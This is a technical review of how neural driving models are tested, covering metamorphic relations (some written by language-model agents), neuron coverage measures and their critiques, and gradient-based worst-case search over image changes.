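Deng and colleagues tested three designs, Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101, on 942 images from A2D2, a German driving dataset. VGG16 and ResNet101 are image classifiers that the team adapted to output a speed or a steering angle. The table gives the share of tests that violated each speed relation.

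| Change | Required response | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at the roadside | Slower | 55% | 9% | 13% |
| Pedestrian at the roadside | At least 10% slower | 97% | 89% | 89% |
| Pedestrian at the roadside | At least 30% slower | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian, then a closer one | Slower, then slower still | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Speed limit sign | Slower | 57% | 9% | 15% |
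| Night | Slower | 93% | 29% | 24% |
| Night | At least 30% slower | 99% | 92% | 62% |

(The paper also prints 86.47% for VGG16 in the first row, but its count of 46 violations in 532 tests gives 8.65%, so the decimal point has slipped.)

Requiring a 10% reduction instead of any reduction raises VGG16's violations from 9% to 89%. The model nearly always lowered its speed for the pedestrian, but usually by less than 10%. The New South Wales handbook that inspired this relation tells drivers to slow down and prepare to stop, but it gives no percentage. Deng and colleagues present the 30% as a setting that users can change. The size of the required reduction is therefore as arbitrary as the tolerance on a steering angle, and it affects the results just as much.

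Requiring only that the speed drop by some amount is a very weak test. A network whose output shifted at random whenever the image changed would pass about half the time, so Epoch's 55% is no better than chance. The two-step relation is harder to pass by luck, because three speeds in random order fall at both steps only one time in six, which would give 83% violations. VGG16 and ResNet101 do much better than this, so they are responding to something, which could be the pedestrian or the edges and mismatched lighting of the cut-out. Pasting a litter bin in the same place would help to distinguish these explanations.

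Deng and colleagues say they derived the speed limit relation from a traffic rule, but they seem to have misapplied it. The Californian handbook rule they quote is about *yield* signs, which require drivers to slow down. A speed limit sign doesn't require that of a car already below the limit, so some of the violations in that row may be good driving.

To check the tool's verdicts, Deng and colleagues showed 345 pairs of images, with VGG16's predictions, to 64 people who had driven for at least a year. The drivers rated on a seven-point scale how real each altered image looked and how reasonable the prediction was, without knowing which pairs the tool had counted as violations. According to the paper, they considered most of the violations meaningful. This is a better check than the DeepTest team's review of their own results, although the drivers were paid 50 cents for about 15 minutes of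 work and so had little reason to think hard about each pair.

### Relations written by language models

RMT still needs a person to read the traffic code and write the sentences it uses. Liang and colleagues describe this manual work as the main obstacle to automating such tests, and say that a later tool, MetaSem, has the same limitation. Language models could do this work instead. *Enhancing autonomous driving simulations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses relations generated by GPT, and Liang and colleagues' AutoMT uses language models at nearly every stage.

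AutoMT divides the work among three "agents", each a language model with its own instructions and tools.

- The M-Agent turns traffic rules into metamorphic relations.
- The T-Agent looks at a recorded driving sequence and describes the time of day, weather, type of road and nearby objects. The program adds the car's recorded speed and steering to this description.
- The F-Agent chooses a relation that suits the sequence, favouring those it has used least, and creates the altered version.

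Liang and colleagues read the German road traffic regulations and the California driver handbook, and selected 38 German and 72 Californian rules. They had a language model propose a vocabulary of road types, changes and expected responses, and refined it with two driving experts. People therefore still do some of the work, although the paper calls the system fully automated.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B, then write each relation in the form "*given* a type of road, *when* AutoMT makes a change, *then* the car should respond in a certain way". This form comes from behaviour-driven development, a way of writing software tests in near-ordinary language. An earlier tool, BMT, applied the same approach to driving models and was presented in 2021 at a workshop held alongside ICSE, a software engineering conference.

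For each candidate relation, GPT-4o answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the traffic rule mentions all the parts of the relation, whether those parts are consistent with each other, and whether the relation fits the rule. AutoMT keeps the candidate with the fewest "no" answers. Since GPT-4o also writes one of the candidates, it may approve its own misreadings.

To add an object, the F-Agent marks an area of the first frame, and the image model FLUX.1-Fill paints the object there. To change the weather or darken the scene, the F-Agent uses InstructPix2Pix, which changes the whole image according to a written command. VISTA then generates the remaining frames.

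### How often people accepted the relations

Three specialists in metamorphic testing judged whether the relations matched the traffic rules. They agreed or strongly agreed in 93.3% of their ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. These percentages fit 90 ratings in each region, or 30 relations rated by three people, which doesn't match the paper's statement that each specialist reviewed every rule. Their ratings were almost unanimous for California but only moderately consistent for Germany. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower consistency for Germany to translation and to unfamiliar signs, such as the St Andrew's cross at railway crossings.

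The rejected relations had the same kind of flaw as RMT's speed limit rule. AutoMT turned a German rule about obeying speed limits into a relation requiring a car to slow down whenever a 50 km/h sign appears. It turned California's "green means go" into a relation requiring a car to keep its current speed at a green light, which is wrong for a car waiting at the junction. Liang and colleagues reply that the F-Agent avoids such cases by matching relations to the car's recorded speed, which would solve the problem if the matching always worked.

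A relation can match the traffic code and still lead to a bad verdict on a particular drive. The licensed drivers in Liang and colleagues' survey agreed with AutoMT's verdicts 66% of the time. Random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed about 50% of the time.

One of the disagreements arose because AutoMT translated a traffic rule inexactly. California requires drivers to stop at a red light, but AutoMT's relation only requires the car to slow down. In one test the network passed by slowing down, and the drivers objected because it hadn't stopped. AutoMT couldn't express the rule exactly because the main responses in its vocabulary are slowing down, turning left, turning right and keeping the current motion. Liang and colleagues blame the networks, which rarely output a speed of zero because of biases in their training data, but the relation should have caught that failure.

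### What AutoMT found

AutoMT takes the median of each network's predictions over a sequence. It then sets the bounds for "slower" or "unchanged" from the variance of the predictions across all six networks in the study, so whether one network passes depends on the others. Adding a seventh, very erratic network could turn another network's violation into a pass without any change in that network's driving.

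Liang and colleagues compared AutoMT with three alternatives that used the same image-editing tools. In the table, a valid test is one that passed their automated checks, and the violation rates are averages over the six networks.

| Source of the relations | Valid, Germany | Violations, Germany | Valid, California | Violations, California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 41% | 19% | 48% | 15% |
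| GPT-4o without traffic rules | 36% | 10% | 32% | 9% |
| GPT-4o with traffic rules but no fixed vocabulary | 32% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Nine relations written by people | 50% | 12% | 39% | 12% |

GPT-4o produced fewer valid tests when given the traffic rules without a fixed vocabulary than when given no rules. It tended to write relations that were too specific for the image editors to carry out, such as one about "a residential street with parked vehicles on both sides". The fixed vocabulary therefore seems to matter more than access to the rules.

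The paper's headline gain of 20.55 percentage points comes from ResNet101 in Germany, where AutoMT's violation rate was 25.71% and the weakest alternative's was 5.16%. AutoMT's lead over the human-written relations ranges from 1 to 14 points across the networks and regions.

Even this comparison probably mixes how often a method's tests are valid with how often its valid tests expose a violation. In the drivers' survey, which used only valid tests, 44% of the tests were violations, far more than the rates in the table, probably because the table's rates also count invalid tests in the total. If so, dividing each violation rate by the share of valid tests gives between 25% and 32% for every method in both regions, except for AutoMT in Germany, at 48%. AutoMT's valid tests in California would then have been hardly more likely to expose a violation than the other methods' valid tests, and it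 would have come out ahead because more of its tests were valid.

AutoMT used 46 different changes, including a dust storm, a crash on the road and a school bus with its hazard lights on, while the human-written method used nine. AutoMT also chose a relation to suit each scene. The human-written method picked one at random and sometimes added a vehicle to a street already full of them. A person choosing from the same nine relations might have closed part of the gap in Germany.

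### Relations in a simulator

In all of these tests, "slowing down" means only that a network predicts a lower number for an edited image. CoCoMagic, a program that Yousefizadeh and colleagues use to compare two versions of a driving system, instead applies its relations in a simulator, where the simulated car either slows down or does not.

It uses 11 relations from earlier papers. Five require the car to slow down, one each for a pedestrian at the roadside, a pedestrian ahead, a vehicle ahead, rain and night. The other six require the steering to stay the same while the car avoids an obstacle, even if the tester changes the size or speed of the car or the obstacle, moves the car, or adds other road users.

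Some of these six relations are hard to defend. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide passes an obstacle of the same width with a gap of one metre, so that their centres are 2.8 metres apart. If the obstacle grows to 2.5 metres wide, the car should steer further out, to 3.15 metres between centres, to keep the same gap. A car that didn't change its steering would satisfy the relation but pass with only 65 centimetres to spare. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report their main results for the five speed relations and say the other six gave consistent results. This suggests that the search works on both groups, but it doesn't show that the relations describe good driving.

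CoCoMagic scores a scene *s* and a change *q* by the gap between the two versions' violations, *E*, and counts negative values (no violation) as zero:

$$Diff(s,q)=\left|\max(E_{new},0)-\max(E_{old},0)\right|$$

In one scene, the car approaches a junction in clear weather, and the program adds rain and a pedestrian on the crossing. The original InterFuser slows down and stops at a safe distance, so its violation is zero. The new version, which Yousefizadeh and colleagues retrained on additional data, keeps going and passes close to the pedestrian. Its violation and the score are both 1.14. Because the formula drops the sign, a scene in which retraining had fixed the same fault would score just as high.

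The search keeps five scenes and five sets of changes at a time, along with small archives of good and varied examples. It combines them in about 500 simulations, each taking around two minutes. If a violation exceeds 0.2, the program runs the test twice more and takes the median, because the simulator's behavior varies between runs.

Over ten runs, the differences that CoCoMagic found had an average score of 1.55, compared with 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm and 1.11 for random search. CoCoMagic also found distinct differences much faster. When the number of distinct differences found was plotted against the number of simulations, the area under its curve was 126% larger than the genetic algorithm's and 169% larger than random search's. The genetic algorithm isn't a strong baseline, since its average score was lower than random search's. Even so, it found more cases than CoCoMagic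 when Yousefizadeh and colleagues accepted milder differences but required them to be very unlike each other.

To keep the scenes realistic, Yousefizadeh and colleagues started the search from about 800 scenes recorded during earlier drives in the simulator and deducted points from tests that strayed from them. With both changes, the tests were 47% closer to the recorded scenes by the paper's distance measure, but the search found 34% fewer distinct differences, and their average score fell by 35%. Neither starting from recorded scenes nor deducting points had a statistically significant effect on the score by itself.

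Four industry experts also rated ten of the if-then rules that CoCoMagic produces to explain where the two versions differ, and found them easy or very easy to understand in 31 of 40 ratings. The questions covered how clear the rules were and how well they helped to decide what to test next, so a clear rule could still describe a "fault" that exists only because a relation wrongly ruled out steering further around a wider obstacle.

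## Whether neuron coverage leads to real failures

DeepXplore and DeepTest both use neuron coverage to choose among altered images. Their developers hoped that images that activate new neurons would also expose new failures. DeepXplore's own digit experiment gave some reason to doubt this, because the program found fewer disagreements when it was also set to increase coverage.

Researchers have made three separate claims for coverage:

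- tests with higher coverage are more varied
- raising coverage finds more failures
- a network is more robust if its tests reach high coverage.

Each could be true without the others. A good network may steer correctly on a thousand frames from every kind of road and weather, while a network that handles fog badly may fail on a thousand nearly identical foggy frames. Running tests, however varied, makes a network more robust only if someone fixes the problems they reveal.

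### Finer ways of counting

Basic neuron coverage doesn't measure how far a neuron's output exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, outputs of 0.21 and 0.99 count the same. DeepGauge, a testing tool from 2018, introduced several finer measures, most of which compare a neuron's output with its range during training. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) defines these measures.

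| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Splits each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and takes the share of all sections that the tests reach |
| Boundary coverage | The share of regions above and below the training ranges that the tests reach |
| Strong activation coverage | The same, but only for the regions above |
| Top-*k* coverage | The share of neurons that are among the *k* strongest in their layer for at least one test |
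| Top-*k* patterns | The number of different combinations of strongest neurons across the layers |

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and the tester divides that range into ten equal sections. Three test images give outputs of 0.4, 0.8 and 12. The first two fall in the same section, so *k*-multisection coverage is 1/10. The third is above the training range, so boundary coverage is 1/2 and strong activation coverage is 1. With a threshold of 0, basic coverage reaches 1 after the first image.

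Boundary coverage rises only when an image pushes a neuron's activation outside its range in training. Such an image could show a rare road situation or be so distorted that no camera would record it.

The number of top-*k* patterns was nearly useless as a measure because it was close to a count of the images. Yan and colleagues found that it rose almost in a straight line as they added images, whether or not they had altered the images to cause errors.

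### DeepTest's greedy search

DeepTest's guided search starts from a recorded frame and applies two randomly chosen alterations at random settings. If the new image activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, the program saves the image as a later starting point and queues the two alterations to try again. Otherwise, it discards the image and tries another pair. After a set number of failed attempts, it moves on to the next image.

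This raised coverage efficiently by one measure. On the convolutional part of Chauffeur, 254 images from the guided search reached 88% coverage, while 7,000 unguided images reached 75%. (Applying all 70 simple alterations to 100 frames gives 7,000 images.)

But the 254 are only the images that the program saved. It also had to run the network on every image it rejected, so the guided search may have needed far more than 254 runs. The guided images also combine alterations, while each of the 7,000 has only one, so some of the extra coverage may come from the combining rather than the guidance. A fairer test would compare the search with random combinations, using the same number of runs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' pairwise method would be another good comparison, since it chooses combinations without using any information about neurons.

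Tian and colleagues compare coverage with and without guidance, but they don't make the more important comparison of how many violations each search finds in the same number of images. We therefore can't tell from the 820 violations found by guided search whether coverage helped to find them. Stacking several distortions on one frame would probably cause many violations anyway.

They report a rank correlation between an image's neuron coverage and the network's steering angle of −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. A rank correlation of 1 means that ordering the images by coverage also orders them by steering angle, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Squaring the values gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for, which is about 1% for Chauffeur and Rambo and 61% for Epoch.

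Neuron coverage is a fairly good indicator of which way the road bends in Epoch, but a very poor one in the other two networks. Epoch's correlation is with the steering angle, not the steering error, so a network that took every bend perfectly could have the same correlation.

### Failures without new coverage

Li, Ma and colleagues raised an early objection to neuron coverage in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). As Yan and colleagues summarise it, the failures that earlier papers attributed to high coverage more likely came from searches that were already looking for wrong answers. Dong, Liu and colleagues, in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), cite the same work for a related finding, that images which fool a network lie throughout the space that coverage measures divide up. If so,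 a tester can find these images without reaching uncovered regions.

The argument fits DeepXplore well because its objective rewards disagreement between models as well as coverage. It fits DeepTest less well because the greedy search looks only for inputs that activate new neurons, without checking whether the steering got worse. The stacked distortions are a more likely explanation for the failures DeepTest finds.

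Yan and colleagues tested the objection on eight image classifiers. They compared DeepHunter, which alters images at random and uses coverage to choose which ones to alter again, with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD uses the network's gradients to search for changes that cause a wrong answer, while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit. They generated 1,000 images with each method for each network and counted how many the network misclassified.

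| Images | Network | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 92.5% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-4 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| Small photographs | VGG-16 | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| Small photographs | ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| House numbers | SADL-1 | 61.7% | 100% |
| House numbers | SADL-2 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | SADL-3 | 64.4% | 100% |

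PGD beat DeepHunter on seven of the eight networks. It also changed the images much less, measured by the largest change to any single pixel. Yan and colleagues admit that this measure is unfair to DeepHunter. Shifting an image one pixel sideways leaves it looking the same, but can turn a pixel at the edge of a white digit from black to white.

The table shows that gradient-based methods find failures more reliably than DeepHunter, but it doesn't show that coverage is unhelpful. DeepHunter uses coverage, but it also lacks gradients and relies on ready-made changes such as rotations and blurs. Any of these could explain the gap. Isolating the effect of coverage would require running DeepHunter with and without it.

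In another experiment in the same paper, Yan and colleagues modified the gradient search to find failures while limiting the change in coverage. The search still succeeded almost 100% of the time on all the networks. A search therefore doesn't need new coverage to find failures in these classifiers, although new coverage might still lead to failures of a different kind.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison and added satellite images, a larger network and a single-step gradient method that needs less computation. The gradient methods again caused significantly more misclassifications (*p* < 0.001).

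They also tested whether DeepHunter performed worse because it used rotations and blurs. They built one version that could only change pixel values directly, for example through brightness or noise, and another that could only shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur images. The two didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.45), so the choice of alterations probably doesn't explain DeepHunter's weaker performance.

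Yang and colleagues' replication contradicts one explanation in the earlier study by Yan and colleagues. Yan and colleagues found that training a network on PGD images didn't protect it from DeepHunter's images, and blamed the rotations and blurs that PGD can't produce. The replication confirmed the finding, but PGD training didn't repair the failures even when DeepHunter could only change pixel values, so the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

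### Pushing coverage up directly

Perhaps a search that tried harder to raise coverage would do better. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built one by adding a coverage term to two gradient searches, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack. For CW, the program looks for the change δ to an image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

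$$\alpha L(h(x+\delta),y)+\|\delta\|_p+\lambda\sum_{l}div(out_l(x+\delta),U)$$

The first term falls as the output of the network *h* moves away from the correct answer *y*. The second is the size of the change. The third measures how unevenly the outputs are spread across the neurons of each layer *l*, compared with a perfectly even spread *U*. Making the outputs more even tends to raise neurons with low outputs above the threshold, and the weight λ sets how much evenness matters compared with finding a failure.

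Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks: six classifiers and two steering networks from DeepXplore. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images the network got wrong, one for each network and attack at each of four coverage thresholds.

Harel-Canada and colleagues' results seem to show no dependable relationship between neuron coverage and failure detection in either direction. They draw a stronger conclusion, that raising coverage is likely to harm the detection of failures. Of their 64 correlations, eight couldn't be calculated and most of the others were weak. Thirty-three were negative, and only two were both positive and strong (0.7 or more). Those two don't add much evidence, since both come from one small digit classifier under the same attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. Averaged over the networks, the correlation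 was between −0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, and −0.38 for the eighth (CW with a threshold of 0).

The design also makes coverage look worse than it may be. As Harel-Canada and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. A large λ makes the program put less weight on finding failures, so we'd expect it to find fewer, however useful coverage is. They note that they measured correlation rather than causation, and they don't claim that coverage is useless. Still, a tester with limited time who works on activating neurons has less time to search for wrong answers.

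They also used two automatic scores to measure how natural the images looked. One of them, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the features that an image-recognition network finds in the altered and original images. A lower distance means more natural images. Higher coverage usually went with less natural images, and only one of 64 results showed a strong relationship in the opposite direction. However, several correlations with FID in the paper's table are negative, including three for a steering network, so its claim that coverage "invariably increases FID" is too strong.

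### The steering networks in that experiment

The most direct evidence so far on coverage and steering failures comes from two steering networks, which Pei and colleagues called DAVE-orig and DAVE-norminit, running on Udacity images. Harel-Canada and colleagues report correlations between coverage and the share of images that counted as failures. They give none for DAVE-norminit under CW, perhaps because its failure rate never varied.

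| Network and attack | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig, CW | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| DAVE-orig, PGD | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.34 |
| DAVE-norminit, PGD | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

Nothing here suggests that higher coverage leads to more steering failures. At DeepTest's threshold of 0.2, all three values are slightly negative.

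However, the experiment isn't a strong test of the idea, because the coverage term barely raised coverage on these networks. At the 0.2 threshold, it raised DAVE-orig's coverage by an average of 4.4% of its starting value, from 13.3% to about 13.9%. At 0.5 and 0.75, average coverage fell. DAVE-norminit's coverage rose by 27% of its starting value at the 0.2 threshold, but by less than 3% at 0.5. If coverage hardly changes, its correlation with failures is weak evidence of what would happen if a tester doubled it.

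The starting value of 13% isn't comparable with DeepXplore's figures. Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 neurons in DAVE-orig instead of DeepXplore's 1,560, probably because they treat every position in a filter's output grid as a separate neuron.

Harel-Canada and colleagues divide the range from −25 to 25 degrees into 25 intervals of 2 degrees each, and count a failure when the network's angle falls in the wrong interval. The middle interval runs from −1 to 1, so the test counts a failure if the correct angle is 0.9 degrees and the network returns 1.1, but passes the network if the correct angle is −0.9 and it returns 0.9, an error nine times as large. Many of the counted failures could be differences that no passenger would notice.

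The results for naturalness are clearer. Under PGD at the 0.2 threshold, the correlation between coverage and FID was 0.97 for DAVE-orig and 0.78 for DAVE-norminit, so image sets with higher coverage were generally less natural. Across all networks, more than half of the naturalness results for PGD weren't statistically significant, but correlations this high are unlikely to be due to chance.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran the published versions of DeepXplore and DeepTest and found no strong positive correlation between coverage and failures for either tool. Many of the generated driving images were completely white but kept the original steering label.

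DeepTest's settings make this easy to reproduce. Suppose the search adds 100 to every pixel and then multiplies the result by 3. Even a black pixel becomes 300, above the maximum of 255, so the whole image turns white. Both settings are within DeepTest's ranges, and the greedy search can apply them one after the other. If the white image activates a new neuron, DeepTest saves it as a useful test.

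Tian and colleagues judged only 6% of the violations from their guided search to be false positives. That rate is believable only if blank images were rare in their run or the networks' steering angles for blank images mostly stayed within the tolerance. In either case, rising coverage is no evidence that the search is reaching new driving situations.

### Does higher coverage mean more variety?

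A set of images with high coverage does not necessarily contain many different things, although the overlap that Pei and colleagues found between images of the same digit makes such variety plausible. Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example in which one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A single image with both objects activates both neurons and completes their coverage, so the tester has no reason to try a vehicle without a sign, a sign without a vehicle or an empty road.

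A set of *n* neurons that are each either on or off has 2<sup>n</sup> possible patterns of activity. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, but a single image that switches on all ten gives 100% coverage. Real networks are more complicated, since one neuron may respond to cats, foxes and cars.

Raising neuron coverage can make a test set worse, as measured by the variety of the network's answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues began with 30 images of each digit, all of which the network classified correctly. They had measured beforehand that 8s tend to activate the most neurons and 6s the fewest. When they altered the images to raise coverage, it rose by about 40%, but the network now classified 45% of the images as 8s, up from 10%. Making other digits look like 8s to the network was an easy way to raise coverage.

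Something similar could happen with steering. If sharp bends activated more neurons than straight roads, the search would push images towards whatever the network treats as a sharp bend. The data on the two steering networks don't show this. Of the 12 correlations between coverage and the evenness of the steering outputs, eight were positive, though mostly weak. But the coverage term had so little effect on these networks that the correlations don't settle the question either.

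Coverage also reaches its maximum quickly, as DeepXplore's 100% on the DAVE networks showed. Yan and colleagues found that for one digit classifier, the original training images already gave 100% coverage at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. Once coverage reaches 100%, testers can't use it to tell a good new test from a useless one, even though their tests include only a tiny fraction of the ways a road can look.

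### Coverage as a sign of robustness

Dong and colleagues asked whether networks with high coverage are more robust. They trained 25 image classifiers on digits and small photographs, then retrained each in three ways on images designed to fool it. This gave 100 networks and took more than 6,100 GPU hours. They measured each network's coverage on the same standard test images.

They measured robustness in two ways. The CLEVER score estimates how much an image must change before the network's answer can change, so a higher score means a more robust network. The global Lipschitz constant limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input, and it depends only on the network's weights.

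Neuron coverage had a correlation of −0.16 to −0.29 with the CLEVER scores and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The correlation is Kendall's τ, which is based on how often, across all pairs of networks, the one with higher coverage is also more robust. Ignoring ties, the network with higher coverage was less robust in about 58% of pairs for a τ of −0.16 and about 65% for −0.29. Strong activation coverage had a weak positive correlation with the CLEVER score on the photographs, but none on the digits.

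This is good evidence that high coverage does not indicate a robust network. It has less bearing on whether coverage helps to find failures, because Dong and colleagues kept the test images fixed and changed the network, whereas a tester chooses images for a single network. In ordinary software too, nobody would judge which of two programs has fewer bugs by comparing how many lines each executes on the same tests.

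In a second analysis, closer to how testers use coverage, Dong and colleagues compared how much the new images raised coverage with how much more robust the network became after retraining on them. They found no correlation for any coverage measure except top-*k* coverage, which had a negative correlation on the photographs. The results also depended on the design of the network. The GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite pattern to the others, so these numbers may not hold for a steering network.

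Yan and colleagues built 11 training sets, each containing the one before it plus 250 images that raised coverage. Coverage rose at every step, but none of their 11 measures of robustness improved steadily. Across all the networks, correlations between coverage and these measures ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. Yang and colleagues got the same result and found no significant difference between retraining on images that raised coverage and on images that didn't.

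All of these studies define robustness as resistance to deliberately misleading changes, usually tiny ones. A steering network could be bad at resisting such changes but still handle rain well, or the reverse. The studies undermine the general claim that high coverage means a robust network, but they don't measure robustness to conditions like rain, which a driver would care about most.

### Surprise adequacy

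One response was surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019. It measures how unusual the whole pattern of neuron activity is, instead of counting neurons separately. They thought a good test should be surprising compared with the training data, but not too surprising.

The likelihood version records the outputs of a chosen layer for every training image and uses them to estimate how common any given pattern is. If *f*(*x*) is the estimated density for a new image *x*, its surprise is

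$$LSA(x)=-\log f(x)$$

A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. Yan and colleagues define the distance version, which is for classifiers, as the distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class divided by the distance to the nearest training image of any other class. An image classified as a 4 that is 2 units from the nearest 4 and 8 units from the nearest 9 scores 0.25. If the distances are 6 and 8 units, the image scores 0.75 and is much closer to being ambiguous.

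To turn surprise into coverage, the tester divides the range of surprise values into buckets and counts how many the tests reach. Yan and colleagues used 1,000 buckets and, for the likelihood version, set the upper limit of the range at 2,000.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tried surprise adequacy on DAVE-2 and Chauffeur as well as on classifiers, which makes it more relevant to driving than most of the measures above. Only the likelihood version applies directly to a steering network, because such a network has no classes. Surprise adequacy also uses how strongly each neuron responds, and a hundred copies of one foggy frame would fill only one bucket.

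A measure of surprise still cannot distinguish an unusual road from an unusable image. A road in heavy snow and a blank white picture would both be surprising to a network trained on sunny Californian roads. The tester has to set a limit on surprise, and the right limit probably differs between networks and layers. DeepRoad's input check has the same problem.

On classifiers, surprise adequacy was no better a guide to robustness than the older measures. In Yan and colleagues' study, its correlations were as weak as those of the older measures. In Dong and colleagues' study, the likelihood version correlated negatively with the CLEVER score on photographs and did not correlate significantly with it on digits.

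### NLC and the case against it

The most ambitious reply is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues presented at ICSE in 2023. They listed eight requirements for a coverage measure. For example, it should use neurons' exact outputs instead of thresholds, account for how neurons vary together, and need no settings chosen by the tester. In their experiments, NLC outperformed the earlier measures.

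NLC is based on covariance, which is large when two neurons' outputs tend to rise and fall together. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, or how widely its outputs spread. If layer *l* has *m*<sub>l</sub> neurons and ς<sub>ij</sub> is the covariance between neurons *i* and *j* over all the tests, then

$$NLC=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}|\varsigma_{ij}|$$

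The formula needs no categories, so a tester could apply it to a steering network.

In January 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argued in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC isn't really a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower it. Suppose a layer has one neuron and two tests give outputs of +10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

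Yuan and colleagues noticed this problem and proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. If the program runs the +10 and −10 tests first, NLC reaches 100 and the other two make no difference. If it runs the +5 and −5 tests first, NLC reaches 25 and then rises to 62.5, so the same four tests give a final score 37.5% lower. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with real networks, changing the order lowered NLC by up to 10.42%.

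NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from it when to stop. And it discards much of the information in the covariances by adding them up. Kim and colleagues give this pair of examples for a layer of three neurons:

$$\Sigma_1=\begin{bmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{bmatrix}\qquad\Sigma_2=\begin{bmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

In the first matrix, neuron 2 varies with both of its neighbours. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is independent. The entries of each add up to 16, so NLC gives the layer 16/9, or about 1.78, in both cases. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the first and 48 for the second.

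The determinant wouldn't suit most steering tests. It is zero whenever one neuron's output is constant or exactly determined by the others'. This always happens when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test images, so a layer with 1,000 neurons would score zero for any set of up to 1,000 images. Kim and colleagues accept that the determinant takes a lot of computation and does not solve NLC's basic problems.

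Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence that NLC beats its rivals. Yuan and colleagues compared three sets of images: 10,000 real ones, 10,000 made by adding random noise to only 100 real ones, and 100,000 made in the same way. They assumed that a good measure should rank the real images highest and the smaller noisy set lowest. Kim and colleagues object that noisy copies may be new and varied inputs for a network even if a person sees duplicates. This objection is not very convincing for testing driving models. Ten thousand different road scenes are a better test than 100 scenes with noise, so a measure that ranked them the other way round would be a poor guide.

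Their argument about failures is stronger. Yuan and colleagues also assumed that a set of images that fool the network should have higher coverage than an ordinary test set. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers much less of the program than a full set of passing tests. Coverage measures how much of a system the tests have exercised, and a set of only failures may exercise a small part of it. Showing that a coverage measure rises on known failures therefore doesn't validate it, though several papers in this field argue for their measures this way.

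Two of the critique's authors, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also invented surprise adequacy, so they have an interest in a rival measure, but anyone can check the arithmetic. They also say that Yuan and colleagues properly designed their experiment on using NLC to guide how images are altered, and agree that NLC could still be useful for that purpose. A tester using it this way on a steering network would need to check the images separately, because a blank frame that pushes many neurons to extreme values would also raise NLC.

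## Worst-case search by gradients and by scene parameters

A tester who wants failures doesn't have to look for new neuron activity first. A search can aim directly for the altered image that moves the steering angle the most:

$$\max_{c\in C}\ |f(T(x;c))-f(x)|$$

Here *f* is the steering network, *x* is the seed image and *T*(*x*; *c*) is the seed image altered with setting *c*. The set *C* contains every setting the tester allows. For example, it might contain all brightness shifts of up to 50 levels, every possible picture on a roadside billboard, or every kind of night that a generative model can produce.

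Worst-case searches differ in what *C* contains and how they explore it. DeepXplore uses gradient ascent, a powerful search method, but its lighting tests varied only one number.

### Brightness shifts and free pixel changes

For a small enough change, a steering network behaves almost like a linear function. If δ<sub>i</sub> is the change to pixel *i*, then

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

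where the gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> is the number of degrees by which the angle moves when pixel *i* rises by one level.

A uniform brightness shift adds the same amount *e* to every pixel, so the angle moves by *e*|Σ*g*<sub>i</sub>|. If each pixel can instead move up or down separately by as much as *e*, the worst choice raises every pixel with a positive gradient and lowers every pixel with a negative one, which moves the angle by *e*Σ|*g*<sub>i</sub>|.

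Suppose a toy image has four pixels, with gradients of 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.25 degrees per brightness level. The gradients sum to −0.05, so brightening the whole image by *e* levels moves the angle by 0.05*e* degrees. Their absolute values sum to 0.85, so changing each pixel by *e* levels in either direction can move the angle by up to 0.85*e* degrees, 17 times as far. Changing each pixel by 3 levels, which hardly anyone would notice, can therefore move the angle as far as brightening the whole image by 51 levels.

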